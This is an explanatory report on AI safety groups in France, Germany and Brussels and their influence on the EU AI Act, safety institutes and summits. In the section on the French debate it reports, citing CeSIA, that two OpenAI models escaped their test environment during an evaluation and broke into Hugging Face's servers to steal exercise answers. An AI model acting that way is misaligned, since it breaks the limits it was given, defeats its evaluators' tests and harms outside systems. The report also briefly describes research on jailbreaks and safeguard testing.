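# AI safety groups in continental Europe and their influence on AI policy

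## What these groups are and how European AI policy is made

AI safety groups in continental Europe are non-profits, think tanks and research centres that work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most are small, and most started after about 2020, in Paris, Berlin, Brussels and a few other cities. They train newcomers, publish research, propose wording for EU rules and campaign in the press. In a typical example, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French centre CeSIA wrote an open letter asking the EU's heads of government to fully enforce the EU's rules on the most advanced AI and to build up the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* summarised the letter in November (Uuk, 2026). It is hard to establish whether letters like this change anything.

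### AI safety and where it began

AI safety covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital network, and loss of human control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Other safety work, such as securing a company's servers so that nobody can steal a dangerous model, does not involve alignment. Policy groups mostly work on safety measures other than alignment, because a law can require a test or an incident report far more easily than it can specify a system's goals.

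Many of the groups began in effective altruism or take money from its donors. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. It took shape in Oxford around 2010 and at first focused mainly on charity for the global poor. Some members came to think that additional money would do more good if spent on preventing a catastrophe from AI, because the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on it.

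The field's early institutions were all in Britain and the United States. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and academics at Cambridge started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the control of advanced AI since the 2000s. The companies building the technology also started nearby, DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco, and the largest donors were close by too. In 2018, a student in Lyon or Leipzig who wanted to work on the subject mostly had to read about it in English and then move. The term "Anglophone hubs" refers to these older and larger communities in London, Oxford, Cambridge, the Bay Area and Washington.

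"Continental groups" are organisations based in continental Europe, regardless of who funds them. Some organisations are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute, for example, was founded in the United States but has EU policy staff, an entry in the EU's lobbying register, and a website and newsletter on the AI Act. It describes itself as a non-profit working to reduce extreme risks from transformative technologies.

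### How an EU law is made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws and collects views before drafting them. The consultation usually lasts 12 weeks, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Consultation in the EU law-making process* (2024), and the Commission publishes every contribution online. The Commission's *Planning and proposing law* also mentions meetings, workshops and consultations with selected organisations. Outside groups can influence a law most easily at this stage, since officials have not yet committed themselves to a text, though young organisations are also most likely to miss it.

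Once the proposal is out, anyone can comment on it for another eight weeks. EPHA (2025), a network of public-health organisations, notes in its guide for campaigners that civil society makes less use of this route. The advantage of commenting at this stage is that groups can usually write what they like, whereas the earlier consultation limits them to a questionnaire.

Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, then each work out a position. In Parliament the work falls to a committee and its rapporteur, the member who drafts the report and speaks for Parliament on the proposal. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who coordinate their group's amendments, as the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains. An outside group with draft wording to offer therefore needs to persuade only a handful of offices. The Council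 is harder to influence from Brussels. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes a working party of national experts for technical points and a committee of ambassadors for political ones, and both follow instructions from their national governments. A group in Paris or Berlin that knows its own ministry can have more influence there than a bigger group in Brussels.

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. They work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff deal with the technical points, and politicians negotiate the rest. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) counts 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024, and 297 of the period's 415 legislative files went through at least one. Parliament's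 rules do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss, and the EU's court has remarked that the minutes are uneven and do little to make up for this.

Outsiders do not take part in trilogues, but they can brief the negotiators, ask a national official to raise a point, or publish an open letter in the week of a meeting. Once the negotiators reach a deal, outsiders have almost no chance to change the text. Members of Parliament may still propose amendments, but any that passed would reopen the talks with the governments.

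After a law takes effect, officials still write guidelines and templates, and an authority chooses whom to investigate and how hard. Under the AI Act, outsiders can comment on many of the draft guidelines and templates; Uuk lists one feedback round that runs until 15 January 2027. They can also seek a place on the Act's Advisory Forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members, or on its Scientific Panel of experts. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that since August 2026 any person or organisation can complain to the Commission's AI Office about a suspected breach in the Office's field, and that people who work with AI companies can report one through a confidential channel.

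### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes requirements on high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications (European Commission, *AI Act*). Most other systems face light rules or none. The draft was still before Parliament and the Council when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) says the release caught European policymakers off guard. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Continental groups lobbied on these rules, and this is where they claim the most influence.

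The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) and the Council of the EU give the dates of the legislative stages, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives most of the later dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal after three days of talks |
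| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |

The Omnibus shows that a clause won in trilogue can later be lost. Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025, and the law firm Cooley dates the Omnibus's publication to 24 July 2026. The process took eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the two August dates for general-purpose models.

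The heaviest duties on that track apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The legal definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, includes foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, according to the law firm Steptoe.

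Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for the provider, the company that puts such a model on the EU market. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and keep the model secure against attack. A voluntary Code of Practice tells providers how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among its signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

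No outside party has to inspect an AI model before its release. CeSIA emphasizes this in *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), a newsletter from July 2026. A pressure cooker needs a third party's certificate before it can be sold in Europe, while AI developers assess their own models against thresholds of acceptable risk that they chose themselves.

The AI Office can now check providers' compliance afterwards. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it may demand documents and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model taken off the market. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and holds the formal powers in reserve.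 It soon used those powers, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

### Safety institutes and summits

Continental groups also work on AI safety institutes, which are outside the EU's lawmaking. These are government bodies that test advanced models and advise ministers. Britain set up the first one in November 2023, and several now use "security" instead of "safety" in their names. France announced its version, INESIA, in January 2025, and Germany decided to create its own, DE-AISI, in June 2026. These bodies generally cannot fine a company or ban a model, so their influence depends on whether developers give them access and whether ministers take their advice.

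The first of a series of international AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in England, also in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration there on the risks of the most advanced AI. The next summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Summits produce declarations and voluntary promises from companies, but no binding law. The host government has a large say over the agenda, so a group with contacts in its ministries has a chance to influence the summit that no EU procedure would give it.

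### Access, uptake and counterfactual effect

People use "influence" for achievements of very different size. Suppose an invented group, Lantern, wants the law to make AI developers report serious incidents within 72 hours. Lantern has *access* if someone with a say in the law, such as the rapporteur's adviser, meets with it and reads its memo. It has *uptake* if the final law includes the 72-hour deadline. It has *counterfactual effect* only if that part of the law would have been different without Lantern's work.

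Lantern's annual report will probably treat the adoption of its proposed deadline as evidence of the group's influence, which may well be a mistake. EU data-protection law already gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and an official who needed a number could have copied it from there. A consumer association with ten times Lantern's staff may also have asked for the same deadline.

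Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal-protection campaigns, splits a policy's chance of success into a baseline and whatever lobbying adds. Suppose the 72-hour clause had a 60 percent chance of adoption without Lantern and a 75 percent chance with it. Lantern's effect is then 15 percentage points, which would be a very good return on five salaries. But nobody can observe either probability, only that the final law contains the clause. When Animal Ask searched the academic literature for estimates of lobbying's added effect, it found only one study that isolated it, on one issue in one setting. It advised against using published figures to model the effects of lobbying. It also reports that lobbyists overestimate their own success compared with objective measures and tend to choose issues on which they expect to win, both of which are reasons to discount success stories.

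*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) compares the three main methods political scientists have tried. Process-tracing follows the steps from a group's request to the decision. It tends to underestimate influence, because private conversations leave gaps in the record that researchers can mistake for a lack of influence. A second method scores how close the outcome came to what each group wanted, which is roughly a measure of uptake. It tends to overestimate influence, because it counts coincidences as wins. The third method is to ask the participants which groups had influence. Their answers are easy to collect but hard to trust, because a group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking a counter-lobby. AI safety groups plausibly have both motives, since they have donors to satisfy and critics who already think them too powerful.

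A group can influence a law even when the final text does not adopt its request. Suppose the final law gives developers 15 days to report, but industry had nearly succeeded in deleting the reporting duty altogether. Lantern may have saved the duty even though it did not get its 72 hours. Dür also points out that measuring influence by how close the final text is to a group's demands is unfair to groups with extreme demands, which can shift a text a long way and still end up far from it. This matters for organisations whose requests often go well beyond what any government is considering.

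Small non-profits can still succeed in EU lawmaking. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) argue that business is on the whole less successful there than citizen groups, though it can protect itself when few groups are in conflict or Parliament's role is restricted. But they measure success by outcomes, so a group that wanted what the Commission was going to do anyway counts as successful.

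The best evidence that the deadline would not have been added without Lantern would be a dated draft that lacks it, a later memo from Lantern, and a next draft that repeats the memo's odd phrasing, along with an official who has no stake in Lantern and remembers where the phrasing came from. A photograph of Lantern's director with a minister is evidence only of access. Even the drafts, memo and official's account would leave open whether someone else would have supplied a similar clause a month later.

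## How the French groups grew out of student associations

In January 2022, students and young researchers founded EffiSciences, a French non-profit that encourages scientists to work on the most serious problems of the century. It chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Many of its early events took place at the Écoles normales supérieures (ENS), a handful of small state schools that admit students by competitive examination and train a large share of France's researchers. One such event was the *AI Interpretability Hackathon ENS Ulm* in November 2022, for which EffiSciences booked a room for three days and offered $2,000 in prizes.

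Two of the three best-known French groups grew out of student associations. EffiSciences' AI unit became CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, and Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, later started SaferAI. The third, Pause IA, is a campaign group that came from a protest movement that began in the Netherlands.

### A ten-day bootcamp

EffiSciences tried several ways of getting students to work on AI safety and published what it learned, including what failed. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, gives these figures for roughly the first year.

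| Activity | People | What followed, by EffiSciences' count |
|---|---|---|
| Two ML4Good bootcamps | 36 | 16 "highly involved" |
| Three university courses | 40 | 5 looking for further training, 2 due to teach the course |
| Two educational hackathons | about 150 | 3 highly involved |
| Introductory talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact |
| Four self-study groups | 20 | worked poorly; some members soon gave up |

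The bootcamp, ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), was clearly the most successful activity. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees lived for ten days in a rented lodge in the countryside. At first, they programmed for about seven hours a day. The trainees started with PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and worked up to each building a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, from scratch. They then learned the basics of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. The evening sessions covered the arguments about AI risk and included talks by researchers. In the last days, the trainees read papers and did small projects.

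Much of the material for the camps came from MLAB, a longer and far more expensive bootcamp in Berkeley. EffiSciences made its camps shorter because it thought most of the benefit came from getting people started, and that they could learn the rest afterwards. The two camps cost about €32,000 in total, or about €900 per participant and €2,000 per highly involved participant. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three highly involved participants, at €4,000 each.

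"Highly involved" is a generous category, though, since it included people who were still studying the subject, writing blog posts or helping to run courses, as well as those with a job in the field. Dana and colleagues also made a stricter estimate of the full-time work that would not have happened without the two camps: 7.4 full-time equivalents in total. That is less than half of the 16, and it is still the organisers' judgement of their own programme.

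The camp was easy to copy, since a local group needed only the teaching notebooks, an experienced teacher and a house. Participants from the first French camp set up a group in Lausanne, which ran its own edition in February 2023, and a German team followed. ML4Good had also run camps in Britain and Brazil by the time it advertised one in Colombia. Singapore had a camp in September 2025, and *Spring '26 bootcamps* listed South Africa and Canada alongside France and Germany. According to CeSIA, the Brazilian camp of July 2024 started or revived four groups in Latin America.

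ML4Good became a separate organisation, funded by the EU's Erasmus+ programme and American philanthropy, including Open Philanthropy. Carolina Oliveira, then one of its two full-time employees, told Gaspar in 2025 that it planned twelve camps that year, at about €30,000 each. She said a round typically drew 130 to 150 applications for some 20 places. Because applicants could now use a language model to write their applications, the staff had added a 15-minute interview, mainly to check whether they really intended to work on AI safety.

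ML4Good's camps, which now last eight days, were originally for students. Its board expected AI to advance fast and wanted people who could start useful work immediately, so the organisation began to recruit professionals. In July 2025 it ran its first camp on governance, which required no technical knowledge (*ML4G is launching its first ever governance bootcamp*, 2025). *Experience report* is an account of a governance camp in Lyon by a mid-career project manager from India, living in Germany, who had no background in machine learning.

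ML4Good (2026) lists the UK's AI safety institute, the European Commission, CeSIA, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute among the employers of the camp's alumni. Segerie (2026), the CV of Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who designed the camp and now directs CeSIA, adds the EU's AI Office and the French AI company Mistral. It also credits CeSIA and ML4Good with moving "hundreds of professionals" into AI safety careers. That figure looks high, because the CV lists more than 20 repeats of the camp, and if 20 camps had 20 participants each, half of all participants would have to change careers for the total to reach 200.

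A list of employers also doesn't show how many alumni there were for each success, or what they would have done otherwise. ML4Good picks the applicants most determined to work on AI safety, who would often have found a way in without it. The staff interview around 40 people and take 20, so they could follow up with the 20 they turned down and compare the two groups. This would be cheap and a much better test than a satisfaction survey.

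### The courses at ENS

The group recruited more effectively through the bootcamp, but it owed its standing to the university course, the Turing Seminar. The seminar's ten two-hour sessions covered the abilities of current systems, the ways those systems might cause serious harm, and interpretability. Segerie taught it for credit at ENS Ulm, ENS Paris-Saclay and in the MVA, a master's programme at Paris-Saclay that trains many of France's AI researchers.

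Few of them then moved into the field. Dana and colleagues think this was partly because the best students wanted internships in France, and there were hardly any in AI safety. They still thought the seminar was worthwhile because it strengthened their credibility and their relations with the universities. Unlike AI ethics, AI safety had no secure place in French academia, and an accredited course was a first step towards one.

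Segerie describes the seminar as the EU's first university-accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI. CeSIA made the same claim for continental Europe in its launch announcement, but with a question mark. The teaching materials grew into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, which Segerie says more than 1,000 students have used.

### From teaching to policy

CeSIA began in the spring of 2024. In an announcement published shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, CeSIA dated its creation to March. But according to its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, EffiSciences established it in May. The centre was not a separate legal entity at first, so on the same page Florent Berthet, who ran EffiSciences and became CeSIA's head of operations, asked donors to give through EffiSciences until CeSIA could register. Both dates may therefore be right, for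 different steps in a gradual separation.

CeSIA planned to do advocacy, technical research and training at once, with a budget for six full-time equivalents. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked in a comment on the appeal whether that was too much for such a small organisation. Berthet replied for CeSIA that the activities supported each other, since courses brought in volunteers and technical work helped the centre make contact with public institutions interested in its tools and expertise. Berthet added that the team would drop something if it felt stretched.

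The main technical project was BELLS, a benchmark for safeguards, which are separate programs that screen what users type into a chatbot, or what it answers, and flag harmful material. Many companies that build on somebody else's model rely on safeguards, but until recently there was little independent testing of them. In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed a set of tests and warned against treating safeguards as a "silver bullet".

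A year later, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) drew attention for finding that six general-purpose models, simply asked whether a request was harmful, all ranked above the five specialised safeguards it tested. The best safeguard, itself built on an older general model, was statistically tied with the weakest of the six, but several other safeguards missed many harmful requests put in plain language. However, the general models often answered requests they had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral's model did so more than half the time.

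The lesson did not hold for long. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems and found that the best specialised filters now recognised harmful content as well as the best general models. Specialised filters also typically ran about five times faster. General models still did better on most tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its restrictions.

CeSIA had been open about why an advocacy group should do such work. It said in its launch announcement that research helps by "creating new narratives" for discussions of AI risk. For BELLS, the narrative was that safeguards were not ready and were full of holes. An organisation that chooses research for this purpose has a motive to keep quiet when the holes get smaller. CeSIA's researcher nevertheless co-wrote the paper reporting that some holes had shrunk, which counts in favour of the centre's technical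 work.

Public outreach started around the same time. By early 2025 the centre had advised or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos passed three million views in a month. CeSIA estimated that this was almost a tenth of the French population using YouTube. The estimate counts every view as a different person living in France, so the real share must be lower, but the audience was still very large for a group of this size. The centre also published an op-ed on red lines with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and the most cited figure among those worried about AI risk.

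In spring 2026 CeSIA commissioned a poll from OpinionWay. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI") reported that 42 percent of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time. Three quarters feared losing control of some AI systems. CeSIA presents these results as a democratic mandate. The poll suggests that many French people share the centre's concerns, though they may still care much more about pensions or hospitals when they vote.

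Policy has gradually become CeSIA's main work. At its launch, CeSIA ran round tables with regulators, the state testing laboratory LNE and Mistral, and contributed to the EU's Code of Practice and the French summit. In late 2025, its paper *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simplifying the rules?") still described the centre as devoted to training, research and information. A few months later, *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* described it as an independent centre of expertise and think tank working to prevent major AI risks. Segerie's CV divides CeSIA's work into French, European and international tracks, the last built around a campaign for red lines. In July 2026, CeSIA published an analysis of all 1,534 contributions to a UN consultation on AI governance.

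CeSIA's staff has not grown with its ambitions. It had eight employees and three freelancers when it announced its launch, and a team of seven in 2026. That May it advertised three more posts, among them a head of policy analysis and a head of communications. CeSIA's *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) set the enlarged team the goal of helping to build, within 18 months, the institutions needed to replace AI companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones. Ten people would be a small team for that work in one country, and CeSIA is trying to do it in Paris, Brussels and at the UN.

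### SaferAI and Pause IA

SaferAI, which Campos founded in 2023, asks AI developers to manage risk the way other dangerous industries do. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers set a tolerable level of risk in advance, look for how an accident could happen, choose measurable warning signs, and decide what they will do when one appears. An AI company might commit, for example, to a particular level of server security before it trains a model that scores above a given mark on a test of hacking ability. An outsider could then check whether the company had kept that commitment.

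The organisation uses this scheme to grade the large developers on their risk management, and in its 2025 ratings none did better than "weak". It also uses the scheme in its work on the European standards committee on AI, where experts write the technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Few non-profits have the patience or expertise for this slow, dull work. But it may have more influence than newspaper articles, because engineers and auditors will use the standards.

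Pause IA is the French branch of PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants governments to agree to an international treaty that halts the development of more powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Its members are mostly volunteers who hold demonstrations, write to members of parliament and argue their case in the media.

One of Pause IA's targets was the government's AI commission, which the prime minister appointed in September 2023 and which reported in March 2024. The commission recommended heavy public investment so that France would not fall behind. Pause IA objected that it had dismissed the risk of catastrophe and that some of its members had a stake in the industry. The members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A government that wants advice on AI can hardly avoid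 asking people who build it, and their presence does not make the report wrong. But the commission had no comparably prominent member to argue the opposite view, and Pause IA was right that this matters for a body advising on both the benefits and the dangers.

If a company were about to release a model that was unusually good at hacking, the three groups would respond differently. CeSIA would brief officials and journalists on what such models have already done and call for an independent test. SaferAI would check whether the company had set a risk threshold beforehand and had the protections it promised. Pause IA would say that nobody should have trained the model. CeSIA and SaferAI need officials, and to some extent companies, to keep meeting with them, which limits how harshly they can speak. Pause IA can say what it likes because it has little access to lose, but it is rarely included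 in those meetings.

### The French dispute over catastrophic risk

All three work in a country with a lot to lose from strict rules. Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and two of its researchers left in 2023 to found Mistral with Mensch, who came from DeepMind. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, also have offices in Paris. French politicians see Mistral as a chance to depend less on American suppliers.

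Both Meta and Mistral built their reputations on open models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Supporters value these models because universities and small firms can study and adapt them without asking permission. CeSIA worries that users can also strip out the safeguards, and that a company cannot recall a downloaded copy from a criminal as it could shut off access to a model on its own servers. The French groups have to make this case to officials who regard open models as a national strength. It has also become harder for France to address this risk alone. CeSIA's July newsletter reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had released an open model close behind the best American ones, without any published safety evaluation.

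Several prominent French scientists think concern about AI catastrophe is mistaken. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has made the most developed argument. Today's chatbots learn to predict text. In LeCun's view, they have no real model of the physical world and cannot plan properly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He expects the new designs this requires to arrive gradually, giving engineers time to correct faults, much as they made jet engines reliable over decades. He also argues that a very intelligent machine would not want to take over, because the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence itself. Engineers would give the machine its goals and build in limits. He therefore thinks strict rules today would achieve little except to eliminate open models and leave a few large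 companies in control, which he considers the greater danger.

Luc Julia, a co-creator of the voice assistant Siri, has long argued that AI is a set of specialised tools with no intelligence of its own. The philosopher and computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia has called the idea of a machine takeover a myth that helps technology companies by making their products look more powerful than they are.

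CeSIA answers LeCun's argument mostly by citing incidents. In its launch announcement, it said it preferred demonstrated failures to abstract claims such as the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. In its July newsletter, it described how two OpenAI models, during an internal evaluation, got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the solutions to the exercises. The restrictions were in the way of the models' task, which is enough to explain what they did without supposing that they wanted power. The incident is a good reply to the part of LeCun's argument about the urge to dominate, since a system can escape control without that urge.

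It is a weaker objection to the rest of LeCun's position. He also thinks that text-predicting models are inherently hard to control, which is one reason he wants to replace them, and a break-out by such a model fits that view quite well. The disagreement is then about how much harm these models can do before something better comes along. On that question, the evidence has shifted towards the groups' view. CeSIA's report on its poll also noted that Anthropic's Mythos had found 271 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Even if that model lacks understanding of the physical world, a criminal with the same ability could do great damage, and achieving that ability did not require a new design.

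The browser vulnerabilities and the stolen answer sheet do not prove that a loss of control that threatens humanity is coming. French official advice has avoided both alarm and dismissal. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the government's advisory council on AI, observed reactions running "from panic to denial". Its *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) began its analysis with the reminder that attackers and defenders have always competed in cybersecurity. CeSIA has to persuade people who think in those terms, and a hacking incident is likely to persuade them more than a warning about extinction.

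## How groups grew in Germany, Brussels and other countries

Unlike the French groups, Germany's best-known AI safety group, the KIRA Center in Berlin, did not start as a student group. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a doctoral candidate at Oxford in the group's early days. KIRA's first recorded work was lobbying on the AI Act. In November 2023, when the trilogue was stuck on how to treat general-purpose models, Privitera told the Berlin news service Table.Media that lawmakers should "limit strict rules to the strongest AI models".

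### KIRA: from the AI Act to data centres

KIRA's full German name means "Centre for AI Risks and Impacts". It joined the federal lobby register on 2 January 2024, some weeks after that interview, so its lobbying began before it registered. Its current entry, the Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026), lists three lobbyists, who together filled 2.25 full-time posts in 2025. They are Privitera, who is KIRA's director, Philip Fox, who has a doctorate in philosophy, and Anton Leicht, who worked for a member of the Bundestag until the end of 2022.

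The register asks organisations which laws or decisions they are trying to change. KIRA gives three answers, which show how its subject widened.

KIRA wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models as well as narrow systems such as driver assistance, and to make the provider of a model responsible for testing and transparency. The alternative was to put these duties on users alone, so a hospital that bought a chatbot would have had to answer for a model it had not trained and could not examine. When negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, KIRA urged the German government to vote for it in the Council.

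KIRA then turned to the German state's own knowledge of AI. In *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI* (October 2024), Privitera and Leicht complained that other countries were quickly setting up AI security bodies and hiring technical talent while Germany showed far too little determination to do the same. Five months later, KIRA was campaigning for a German AI security institute. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute"), Fox and Leicht (2025) argued for it almost entirely on grounds of national security and Germany's place among the powers. Although KIRA has "impacts" in its name, they expressly excluded the general social effects of AI from the institute's remit.

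Its third cause is computing capacity. In September 2025 KIRA answered a government consultation on data centres with a study, which it published the next month. Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025) estimated in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* ("AI data centres in Germany") that Germany has less than 2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and will fall further behind. They described three strategies for the end of 2028 and measured the capacity each would need in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Using AI in some parts of the economy would take 850,000 chips, and using it everywhere would take 3.4 million. Also training Germany's own leading models would bring the total to 6 million, drawing 5.9 gigawatts, about as much as four large nuclear reactors produce. Jupiter, the country's biggest AI supercomputer, has the equivalent of some 24,000 chips, so even the least ambitious strategy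 would take about 35 times its capacity.

The comparison between countries is rough because the underlying data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's supercomputer performance, but Germany clearly has few chips. The centre wants Germany to have more, even though it works on AI risks. Of the study's six recommendations, only better security for data centres is plainly a safety measure. The others concern matters such as energy and planning permission. Fox later co-wrote a scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, and Europe 2031's *About* (2026) argues that Europe can reduce the risks of AI only if it has some leverage over how others develop it. That reason would also fit the study. The position is coherent, but it means a safety group is arguing for the means to train more powerful models.

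The study also brought KIRA a valuable ally in Monika Schnitzer, who chairs the council of economists that advises the German government. A finance official who would ignore a paper on loss of control might well read one with her name on it.

KIRA's staff hold more senior positions than its size would suggest. Daniel Privitera is a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice and a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, according to aidaq.berlin's *Daniel Privitera*. The report surveys the scientific evidence and is written by 96 experts with the support of 30 countries, according to Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera*. KIRA's audience has also grown beyond Germany. Fox is now its European AI policy lead, and in September 2026 he gave a workshop on a new action plan for the EU and its member states. aidaq.berlin's *After Europe 2031* (2026) describes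 the plan as the sequel to the scenario.

### Lunches in Berlin and a campaign from London

AI Safety Berlin is a network for people who work on AI safety or would like to. It rents desks in two shared offices, one of them next door to the Berlin branch of the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports work on new technologies. According to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Lunch, Coworking & Talk with Ben from ControlAI*, visitors on a typical open day can work for free from 10 a.m., introduce themselves at 1 p.m., buy lunch for about €10 and hear a talk at 2 p.m. Newcomers get a short, optional reading list.

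The evening events are bigger. A meetup with a Berlin-based researcher from CeSIA drew 43 people, according to AI Safety Berlin's *AI Safety Meetup*. AI Safety Berlin's *Getting European AI Right*, a discussion with Fox and a co-author of the scenario, drew 206. The network held the discussion with a student initiative at the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy whose students often go on to work in ministries. It has also organised a forum with BlueDot Impact, a British provider of AI safety courses, and invited Berlin's effective altruists.

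Attendance is a poor measure of what an event achieves. EffiSciences kept in touch with only about one in 25 of the people who heard its introductory talks in France. At that rate, organisers would have stayed in touch with eight people from Berlin's best-attended evening. The regular lunches may matter more, since someone who moves to the city for a think tank job can find colleagues there every week. Berlin had no such lunches in the 2010s. Around 2020, the Effective Altruism Foundation moved from Berlin to London, where its research group on the long-term risks of AI continued as the Center on Long-Term Risk.

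The protest group PauseAI also has a German branch, which entered the lobby register in January 2026 as a citizens' movement with an address in Halle. In its register entry, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), the group asks Germany to push for a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments could lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. An international agency modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate would license large training runs.

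ControlAI, a London group, wants a similar ban but lobbies lawmakers instead of trying to organise mass protests. Its staff ask lawmakers for meetings, tell them that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and ask them to sign a public statement. In its 2025 impact report, ControlAI says it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in a little over a year and won the support of more than 110 British ones. That is a remarkable sign-up rate, even considering that signing does not commit anyone to vote for anything.

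In 2026 ControlAI took the method to Germany. Its Lobbyregister (2026) entry dates from 19 January and gives a Washington address because the group's American company registered. In March a freelance adviser, Amir Benjamin Balde, registered to work for the same company. According to the Lobbyregister's *Amir Benjamin Balde* (2026), he contacts members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry officials, arranges background talks and puts them in touch with experts. He is not asking for any particular law.

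ControlAI started its German campaign with material it had barely adapted to the country. Its *Campaign Statement* for Germany lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag. The statement calls for protecting Germans from superintelligence but then demands that "Canada should negotiate" a ban. It also invites members of the House of Lords to add their names and mentions a draft bill presented to "No. 10". These mistakes come from copying a campaign from country to country and are easy to fix. ControlAI would find it harder to match the years KIRA has spent getting to know the ministries. It is also run from London and registered from Washington, so it is not a continental group, whatever it achieves in Berlin.

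### Five organisations in Brussels

Policy organisations open offices in Brussels because the law is made there, but few people in the city came to AI safety through a local student group, which is the opposite of the problem in Lyon and Lausanne. The five best-known organisations in Brussels came to the city in different ways.

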